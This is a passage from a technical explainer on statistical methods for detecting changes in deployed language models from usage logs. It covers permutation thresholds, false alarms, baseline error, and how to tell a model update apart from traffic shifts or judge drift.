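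Nobody knows when the patients' behaviour changed, so Martin and colleagues looked for links between change points and clinical measures. Patients with more VC* change points tended to sleep less efficiently (a correlation of 0.36) and to seek new experiences less (−0.39). Neither link remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and patients with a diagnosed personality disorder had about as many change points as the rest. These results therefore don't show whether VC* found more real changes or more false ones. An operator of a language model could learn more by running VC* on archived logs from a period with a documented update and counting the alarms in the weeks when nothing changed.

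### Why shuffling fails when neighbouring days are alike

Permutation requires that the order of the days not matter. In many logs, however, a day resembles the day before it even after weekday effects are removed, for example because the same users are still working on the same project. Shuffling breaks up these runs of similar days, so the shuffled series show how much the statistic varies for independent days, which is less than it varies in the real series.

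The error grows quickly with the number of features because the test adds up a small excess from each one. Suppose an operator tracks 50 independent features with a long history, and each feature has a correlation of 0.3 between one day and the next. The variance of a four-day average is then 1.55 times what it would be if the days were independent. At the 5% level, shuffled data would give a threshold of 67.5 for the average's Hotelling's T², the part of VC* that responds to shifts in the means. The real, unchanged series would exceed that threshold 73% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the false-alarm rate to 20%. With a single feature and a correlation of 0.3, the rate would be only 12%.

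Similarity between neighbouring days could account for some of VC*'s extra change points. It barely affects the version of Hotelling's test that Martin and colleagues used, because that version checks single days. Their interpolation adds to the similarity by giving each missing day values between those of the days on either side. But the explanation is incomplete, because sample divergence also compares groups of days, as VC* does, and it found only 33 change points.

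Shuffling whole blocks of consecutive days would preserve most of the dependence between days, but it needs a long history. Thirty days make only six blocks of five. If the test compares the latest block with the other five, there are only six possible splits, so the p-value can never be below 1/6.

Alternatively, the operator can model the dependence. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) describes a chart that takes the covariance of its averages from a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each observation from earlier ones. With 50 features, even the simplest such model has 2,500 coefficients, too many to fit to a month of daily data. At most, the operator could fit a separate one-coefficient model to each feature and shuffle the prediction errors.

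### Three tests on the same stream

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how repeated testing without correction affects false alarms on language-model data. The experiment monitored a judge model, which scores another model's answers. After every fifth live item, the current judge rescored one of 200 stored answers that people had already labelled, and each test tracked the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Each run had 1,200 live items, so 240 answers were rescored, and any change came at item 300.

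Li compared three tests on identical streams:

- A rolling z-test compared recent gaps with the baseline at the 0.05 level after every new score. Li describes this as standard industry practice.
- Page–Hinkley is a relative of the CUSUM. Li set its threshold on 60 other streams without a change, so that 10% of them would raise a false alarm.
- A betting test had a threshold that limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

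The table shows results from 60 runs per condition, with the figure for assistants' answers first in each cell and the figure for summaries second. The new-version condition replaced one Gemini judge with another, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The stricter-prompt condition used the same judge with instructions to mark more harshly.

| Test | False alarms with no change | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
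|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

If the 240 z-tests had been independent, nearly every unchanged stream would have raised a false alarm. The overlap between windows reduced the false alarm rate, but not to a usable level. The z-test's detection rates are also misleading. It raised an alarm in every run that contained a change, but the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on answers and 10 of 60 on summaries.

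Page–Hinkley kept its false alarms under control but detected the new version in only 8% of runs on answers, no more often than it raised a false alarm. It might have done better with settings tuned to a smaller shift. The betting test detected the new version far more often but slowly, with a median delay on answers of 498 live items, or about 100 rescored ones. At one rescored item per day, that delay would be over three months.

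The betting test had the advantage of an exact baseline, because the old judge had scored all 200 stored answers and Li therefore knew the normal average gap for that set. An operator who sends fixed prompts could come close to this by collecting many reference answers in advance, but one who relies on logs of users' traffic has to estimate the baseline.

### When the baseline is unlucky

Gandy and Kvaløy illustrate the effect of baseline error with a CUSUM chart designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation. With a threshold of 2.84, the chart has an average run length of 100 if the operator knows the mean exactly. The table gives approximate run lengths for the same chart when the estimated mean is off by one standard error, which is a typical amount.

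| Baseline observations | Mean too low | Mean exact | Mean too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46 | 100 | 248 |
| 100 | 64 | 100 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 100 | 116 |

With 30 baseline observations, about one operator in six gets a false alarm at least once every 46 observations on average. Yet the average run length over all possible baselines is about 160, well above the target, because a few operators have extremely long runs between false alarms.

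Lowering the threshold to bring the average back to 100 makes the problem worse because, as Gandy and Kvaløy note, it produces more charts with short run lengths. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, found a misleading result of this adjustment in published figures for charts that track a feature's variance. Earlier researchers had set each threshold so that the average over possible baselines was 370. With a baseline of 10 groups of measurements, the chart took 13 further groups to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation, compared with 23 for a perfectly known baseline. The chart with the less accurate baseline seemed better only because its threshold was so low that early false alarms were common.

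Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, defend using the average run length for charts that collect a new baseline at every restart, as VC* does. But if false alarms are a year apart, an operator will use only a few baselines while using a product, so one bad baseline can matter a great deal.

VC*'s daily permutation threshold gives it some protection against errors in the baseline. If the order of the days does not matter, the false-alarm rate on any given day is at most 5%, even with a short baseline. The operator loses this protection by replacing the permutation threshold with a fixed one calculated from an estimated mean and covariance matrix. Nascimento and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the average run length shrinks only with the square root of the baseline's size, and warn that a baseline of about 30 observations can leave the run length noticeably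 off target.

### A threshold for the whole monitoring period

The simplest fix is to keep VC* as it is and test at the stricter significance level of 0.00057, which limits the chance of a false alarm in 90 days to about 5%. But a permutation test on a short history has too few distinct splits to produce a p-value that small. A two-day-old update cannot trigger an alarm before day 60 of the history, a three-day-old update before day 23, or a four-day-old update before day 16.

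The stricter level also slows detection later on. In the earlier example, where each of 50 features shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, T² reaches the 5% threshold after four days on average but takes nine to reach the stricter threshold of 89. By then the change has left VC*'s search window, so the test would often miss it unless the operator widened the window.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculates a similar loss of sensitivity for monitoring a model's accuracy within one conversation. If the monitor averages the last 20 answers and the model's normal accuracy is 80%, a single test can detect a drop of 24 percentage points with 80% power. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among 67 tests raises the smallest detectable drop to 38 points. Pooling 18 conversations lowers it to 9 points, so an operator with plenty of traffic can offset much of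 the loss.

Dividing the error rate equally treats the tests as if they were separate, although VC*'s tests overlap. Simulation can take the overlap into account and allow a less strict threshold:

1. Generate many unchanged series as long as the planned monitoring period, such as 90 days.
2. Run the complete daily procedure on each series, including the run-in and the choice of regularisation, and record the smallest p-value in the series.
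3. Choose the threshold that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below.

The p-value is a better choice here than the largest Q_k. Early baselines cover only a few days and often produce very high values of Q_k, so a threshold on the largest value would be too strict for the rest of the period.

This approach requires a realistic source of unchanged data. The operator could resample blocks of days from old logs, but a seven-day run-in is far too short for that, and an undetected update in the logs would distort the threshold. With 1,000 series, 82 test days per series and 1,000 shuffles per test, the program must evaluate 82 million shuffled series, which is a heavy but manageable computation.

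Checking the result on real data would take much longer. Şenol points out that 12 unchanged streams without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22%. By the same formula, the operator would need 59 unchanged 90-day periods without a false alarm, or more than 14 years of logs, to show that the rate is at most 5%.

A new model may also need a new threshold. Şenol set a CUSUM threshold on GPT-4o-mini, and the test raised no alarms in 12 conversations of constant difficulty. With the same threshold, it raised alarms in 3 of 12 such conversations with Llama-3 70B. After a confirmed update, an operator should therefore repeat the simulation with data from the new model.

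### Setting the threshold by average run length

An operator with no fixed end date can instead continue each simulated series until the first alarm and adjust the threshold until the average run length reaches a target, such as a year. These series must be much longer than most logs, so the operator needs a statistical model of normal behaviour that includes the correlations between features and between days. Errors in that model affect the run length just as an unlucky baseline does. Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap would be useful here because it raises the threshold to allow for such errors.

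If the average time to a false alarm is one year and the chance of one is the same every day, 22% of operators get one within the first 90 days. Knoth therefore prefers to limit the probability of a false alarm within the planned period. One of his examples allows a 25% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations, with a baseline of 50 groups of five measurements. Allowing for baseline error raises the threshold by only about 5%, but it increases the average time to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation from 38 observations to 85. For a 50% rise, the average increases only from 8.1 to 9.5. The correction therefore adds little delay if the operator cares mainly about large changes.

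Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart*, still uses the average run length but cuts each run off at the end of the planned period, as factories do for short production runs. This stops a few very long runs from dominating the average. This measure would suit an operator who plans to monitor a model only until its announced retirement date.

### Putting VC* inside an e-detector

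An e-detector, the running total of bets described earlier, guarantees a minimum average run length without simulated data. It requires a score that averages at most 1 under normal behaviour, given all earlier data. VC*'s daily p-values do not provide such a score because they are computed from so much of the same data. If today's p-value is low by chance, tomorrow's will probably be low too, and multiplying the scores based on them would count the same evidence twice.

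Weekly testing solves this. Each week, the operator treats the first of the last seven days as the only candidate change point, computes Q_k, and finds its p-value by shuffling all the days so far. If the order of the days does not matter when nothing has changed, these weekly p-values are independent, because each one depends only on which days fall in the latest week, while the earlier ones depend only on how the older days are arranged among themselves.

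The operator can turn each p-value into a score with the formula 1/(2√p), which Stability Monitor's conversion also uses, and feed the scores into the e-detector. A threshold of 52 guarantees an average of at least 52 weeks between false alarms. If an update produced a p-value of 0.01 every week, the e-detector's total would rise from 0 to 5, then 30, then 155, passing the threshold in the third week. With a p-value of 0.05 every week, the alarm would come in the fifth week.

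This version of VC* is untested, and it would probably be slower than these figures suggest. If the first week after an update raises no alarm, those seven days join the baseline for the second week and make the change harder to detect. Freezing the baseline would keep them out, but then every weekly test would share the same baseline error and the p-values would no longer be independent. The guarantee also fails if neighbouring days are alike, because it still relies on shuffling. A weekly test suits only lasting changes, because one as brief as Anthropic's length limit could begin and end between two tests.

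## Does an alarm show that the model changed?

A good threshold keeps alarms rare while nothing changes, but an alarm does not tell the operator what has changed. A logged feature depends on what users ask, how the system answers and how the operator scores the answer. In the language of probability, each record is a draw from

P(prompt) × P(answer | prompt) × P(score | prompt, answer)

where the bar means "given". A test on logs, whether VC* or a betting test, reacts to a change in any of the three factors, and only the middle one involves the model.

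### Four possible causes

A change in users or tasks can also set off an alarm. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. They also followed about 12,000 users, whose habits hardly changed, so most of the shift came from new users.

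Traffic can also change within a day or two, or over a few months. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), requests about taxes were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, and fell sharply two days later. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November and February, partly because of winter holidays. The weekday adjustment in VC* doesn't remove either effect.

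**A changed model.** This is the cause the operator is looking for.

**The product around the model may have changed.** The system prompt, tools, retrieved documents and default settings all affect answers. All three Claude Code changes were of this kind. In its June report, Anthropic also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each session leaves to the model's judgement. Among sessions that used Sonnet models, the average was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat products, although the users and tasks differed too.

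An alarm can come from a change in the model that scores the outputs, even if the monitored model stayed the same. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a public set of about 100,000 prompts with the Perspective API, which had scored them for toxicity before September 2020. By February 2023, the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same. Rescoring also moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd in a public toxicity ranking of 37 models. One detoxification method's toxicity result, published only months earlier, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, and the researchers found no announcement that explained the drop.

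Several causes can act together. In the hospital data that Zhou and colleagues monitored, doctors might edit fewer of the AI scribe's notes because the drafts have improved or because the doctors have started to trust them too readily. A new model can also change what people ask. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the range of topics participants used ChatGPT for grew steadily and widened markedly after the release of GPT-4o.

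### A rise in refusals without a change in the model

Suppose 10% of requests to an assistant concern a sensitive subject such as medication. The model refuses 11% of these and 1% of all others. The overall refusal rate is 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.0%. A new group of customers then raises the sensitive share to 28%, and the overall rate becomes 0.28 × 11% + 0.72 × 1% = 3.8%. The table compares this change in traffic with an update that makes the model stricter while traffic stays the same.

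| | Before | Traffic changes | Model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive share of requests | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| Refusal rate, sensitive | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| Refusal rate, other | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Overall refusal rate | 2.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

With 2,000 interactions a day, daily refusals rise from about 40 to 76 in both cases. If requests are independent, that increase is almost six standard deviations, so any reasonable test would raise an alarm. Tracking more features would not necessarily distinguish the two cases. Refusals are short, for example, so both changes would also reduce the average answer length.

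Changes in traffic can also hide an update. If the share of sensitive requests rises to 28% while the model's refusal rate on them falls from 11% to 4.6%, the overall refusal rate stays at 2.0%, and a monitor of that rate raises no alarm.

### Adjusting for changing traffic

The simplest remedy is to compare refusal rates within each type of request. In the example, both rates stay the same when only the traffic changes, and the refusal rate for sensitive requests jumps when the model changes. This comparison requires a record of each request's type, or a fixed classifier that assigns types. It also assumes that requests within each type don't become harder or easier over time.

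Reweighting combines the types into a single number again. The operator weights each new interaction by its type's old share of traffic divided by its new share. The weight is 0.36 for sensitive requests and 1.25 for the rest. The weighted refusal rate is then 2.0% after the traffic change and still 3.8% after the model change.

When prompts don't fall into a few neat types, a classifier can estimate the weights by learning to tell old prompts from new ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights in a betting test. The test ranks each new observation's score among the scores in a calibration sample, giving more weight to calibration points whose inputs have become more common. A second monitor tracks only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they shift. If the main test raises an alarm while the inputs look stable, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the relationship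 between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both monitors raise alarms, they conclude that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct.

In an experiment with medical spending data, the unweighted test raised unnecessary alarms after a harmless shift in the inputs, and the weighted test did not. But if the model and its traffic changed in the same week, both monitors would raise alarms, and an operator following the rule would attribute them to the inputs and could miss the change in the model. An alarm can also mean that the estimated weights are wrong. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tables and images, not on a language model's logs.

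Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, test whether data have changed while allowing the context, such as the shares of known subgroups, to vary. They state that every method of this kind must assume that the recorded context accounts for every difference between the periods except the change of interest, and that every context in the new data was possible in the old data. If new customers ask about a subject that nobody raised before, the baseline contains nothing to compare their requests with.

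Adjustment need not reduce power. Cobb and Van Looveren's test was more powerful than an ordinary test when one or two of six image classes had changed, and about as powerful when three or more had. Their results are also a reason to avoid plain shuffling, which VC* uses to set its threshold. If the mix of requests differs between periods, shuffled data no longer show what an unchanged model would produce. Cobb and Van Looveren instead reassign observations to the two periods according to how likely each one's context is in either period.

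For VC*, an operator could instead regress the features on properties of the prompts and test the residuals. This works much better on single interactions than on daily averages. Suppose the share of sensitive requests varied from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point during a 30-day baseline. A regression on the 30 daily averages would predict the refusal rate at a share of 28% with a typical error of about 1.0 percentage point, more than half of the 1.8-point rise it has to explain. Estimating refusal rates from the individual requests in the same 30 days, about 6,000 of which are sensitive, would reduce the error to about 0.1 points.

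The operator should adjust only for variables that the model could not have influenced. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) states that a shift can be read causally only if the adjustment variables come before the outcome in causal order. Follow-up prompts break this rule. If an update makes the model refuse more often, users will rephrase their requests and try again, which increases the number of sensitive prompts in the log. Adjusting for that number would remove part of the update's effect. Using only the opening prompt of each conversation reduces the problem, though some users will start a new conversation after a refusal.

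When traffic and model both change, the operator may want to know how much each contributed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance by varying one factor while holding the other fixed. The split depends on what is held fixed. If the sensitive share rises to 28% and the refusal rate on those requests rises from 11% to 15%, the model's change adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall refusal rate under the old traffic mix and 1.1 under the new one.

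Another approach, suggested by Hicke and Tomlinson's findings, is to monitor a fixed group of long-standing users. This excludes new customers without having to classify prompts. It assumes that dissatisfied users do not leave the group. It also assumes that the group's habits are stable, which the ChatGPT study gives some reason to doubt.

### Comparing with a fixed model or fixed prompts

Some providers offer a dated version of a model that they promise not to change. An operator can send a sample of live prompts to both this version and the current one and monitor the difference between their answers. Because both versions receive the same prompts, a change in traffic affects them similarly. If the results for both shift together, the likely cause is a change in what users are sending or in the scoring model.

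The comparison works only if the dated version and the software that runs it stay fixed, and it is possible only until the provider retires that version. It works best for opening prompts, since later prompts depend on the live model's replies. Zhou and colleagues point out that operators typically have no such parallel stream. Buyers of a finished product, such as Claude Code, usually cannot run last month's version beside today's.

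A set of fixed test prompts is more widely available, and an operator who sends them only after an alarm can collect hundreds of full answers. The operator must have saved answers to the same prompts before the update. Sending the prompts both through the product and directly to the model helps to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the software around it. If only the product's answers have changed, the cause is probably in that software. Unchanged answers do not prove that the model is unchanged, because fixed prompts can miss a change.

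### Checking the judge with human-labelled anchors

None of these remedies works if the scoring model has changed and the operator compares new scores with stored ones. This problem affects a judge's scores but not features such as word count, which fixed code computes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added to a benchmark. Li turns this idea into a sequential test of whether the system or the judge has changed.

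The main monitor tracks the quality of live answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger judge scores a random 30% of them to correct the cheap judge's errors. For each combination of topic and quality criterion, a betting test checks whether the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below normal on a 0-to-1 scale.

The second monitor is the betting test from the earlier comparison with the z-test. Li calls its stored, human-scored answers anchors. The test works as follows:

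1. After every fifth live answer, the strong judge rescores one anchor, chosen at random.
2. The program computes the gap g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1. A judge that becomes 0.1 harsher lowers the average gap by 0.05.
3. For each criterion, one bet pays when the gap is below its original average and another pays when it is above. The wealth in each is multiplied by 1 + λ(q − g) or 1 + λ(g − q), where q is the original average and λ is the stake.
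4. The program raises an alarm when any bet reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. With five criteria and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100.

The stored answers and their human scores are fixed, so changes in users, model or product cannot affect the anchors. An anchor alarm is therefore evidence only of a change in the judge. A harsher judge can also set off the main monitor, because it lowers the scores of live answers.

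A guard window of W live answers settles such cases. If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or at most W answers after it, the verdict is "judge". If no anchor alarm has come by then, the verdict is "system", which covers everything other than the judge that affects live answers. The rule wrongly gives "system" when the judge has changed but the anchor alarm comes more than W answers after the main alarm.

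Li tested the method on 1,498 answers from assistants, scored on five criteria, and 1,498 summaries, scored on four. When Li replaced the judge with a different Gemini model, the method gave a verdict of "judge" in all 60 runs on answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. (The comparison of three tests in the previous section gave 97% for answers, probably because it excluded two alarms that came before the change.) No run ended in a verdict of "system", but this was an easy case because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor detects only falling scores.

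Telling the same judge to mark more strictly was a harder test because it lowered most scores. The table shows how many runs out of 120 had a verdict of "judge". In half the runs only the judge changed, and in the other half the answers also got worse. The last two rows use an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores.

| Change in the judge | Anchors | Guard window | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
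| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 answers | 50 | 91 | 115 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 answers | 150 | 102 | 119 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 answers | 300 | 110 | 120 |
| Artificial drop | 200, one every 5 answers | 50 | 120 | 114 |
| Artificial drop | 50, one every 20 answers | 50 | 22 | 8 |

With too few anchors, the method did worse than guessing. The main alarm typically came about 300 answers before the anchor alarm, so most runs ended in a verdict of "system". The last two rows differ in both the number of anchors and how often the judge rescored one, but rescoring less often increased the delay even with the same number of anchors. With 200 anchors and the stricter prompt, the median delay on assistants' answers was 430 live answers when the judge rescored an anchor after every fifth live answer, and 830 when it rescored one after every twentieth.

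The only downside of a longer guard window is the wait, and at 2,000 interactions a day, 300 more answers arrive in less than four hours. The anchors add a fifth of the cost of having the strong judge score every live answer.

The figure of 110 correct verdicts out of 120 is somewhat generous, because Li counts "judge" as correct even when the answers also got worse. In those cases, the operator knows not to trust the main alarm but does not learn that the product has a real fault. The sensible response to a "judge" verdict is to measure the new judge's normal gap and then check the live answers again.

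The anchors also have to remain good examples. Li notes that human scores go out of date if the standard of quality changes. Because anchors are old answers, they cannot show whether an unchanged judge is unfair to a writing style introduced by an update.

### What it costs to split the traffic

Li's study also shows why a single overall monitor is not enough. In one experiment, only the helpfulness of creative writing got worse, and the cheap judge did not detect the decline. A monitor that pooled all topics missed the mild version of this fault in every run, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected it in about 72% of runs at that scoring rate, in half of the runs at 20%, and in almost none at 10%.

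Pooling scores across all tasks dilutes a drop that is confined to one of them. If creative writing makes up a sixth of the traffic, its average score has to fall by 0.30 to lower the overall average by 0.05, the drop that Li's monitors tolerate.

But splitting leaves fewer observations in each group. Suppose an operator splits 2,000 daily interactions equally among ten request types. The table shows how far one feature's daily average moves, in standard deviations, if interactions are independent.

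| Change in individual answers | All traffic pooled | One affected type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations in every type | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 standard deviations in one type only | 1.3 | 4.2 |

Each design finds one change easily and tends to miss the other. Splitting also worsens the shortage of baseline days. With 50 features for each of ten types, a single covariance matrix would cover 500 features and need at least 501 baseline days to be invertible. Ten separate VC* tests avoid this, but each would need a level of 0.005 to keep the daily false-alarm rate at 5%. At that level, permutation could not detect a two-day-old update before day 21. At a level of 0.05, it can do so on day 9, when the run-in ends and testing begins.

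Li faced the same choice with the anchors and did not split them by topic. Splitting them into six topics would have left about 33 anchors in each and raised the alarm threshold from 100 to 600. Li reasoned that a change in the judge probably affects all topics, and accepted that the test would be slow to detect a change that affected only one topic, such as code.

For VC*, a reasonable compromise is to run one test on features reweighted to a fixed mix of request types, and to keep simple charts of one or two important features for the largest types. The reweighted test keeps most of the data, and the charts can catch local faults without a covariance matrix. Rare types will still have too little traffic for quick detection.

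### When logs cannot settle the question

Even a comparison within request types can give the wrong answer. In the refusal example, the refusal rate for sensitive requests rose from 11% to 29% when the model became stricter. An unchanged model could produce the same rise if some sensitive requests were of a riskier kind that the operator does not record, and that kind became more common. Suppose the model refuses 35% of the riskier requests and 5% of the milder ones. If the riskier requests make up 20% of sensitive requests, the refusal rate is 0.20 × 35% + 0.80 × 5% = 11%. If their share rises to 80%, the rate is 0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 5% = 29%.

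The recorded features therefore look exactly as they would after the update, even though the model is the same. A longer history or a better test cannot tell the two explanations apart, because the data would be the same under both. A finer classification would reveal this difference, but there could be another within the new types. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that apparent changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. A table of logged features probably has the same weakness.

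A jump within the same hour across unrelated request types and long-standing customers is some evidence that the model changed, because a change in users is unlikely to cause it. A jump in one request type is weaker evidence, since an event like the tax deadline can also produce one. Zhou and colleagues warn that explanations proposed by a language model may describe something that accompanies the real cause rather than the cause itself. To attribute an alarm to the model with confidence, an operator needs evidence from outside the traffic, such as stored answers to fixed prompts, a dated version of the model or confirmation from the provider.
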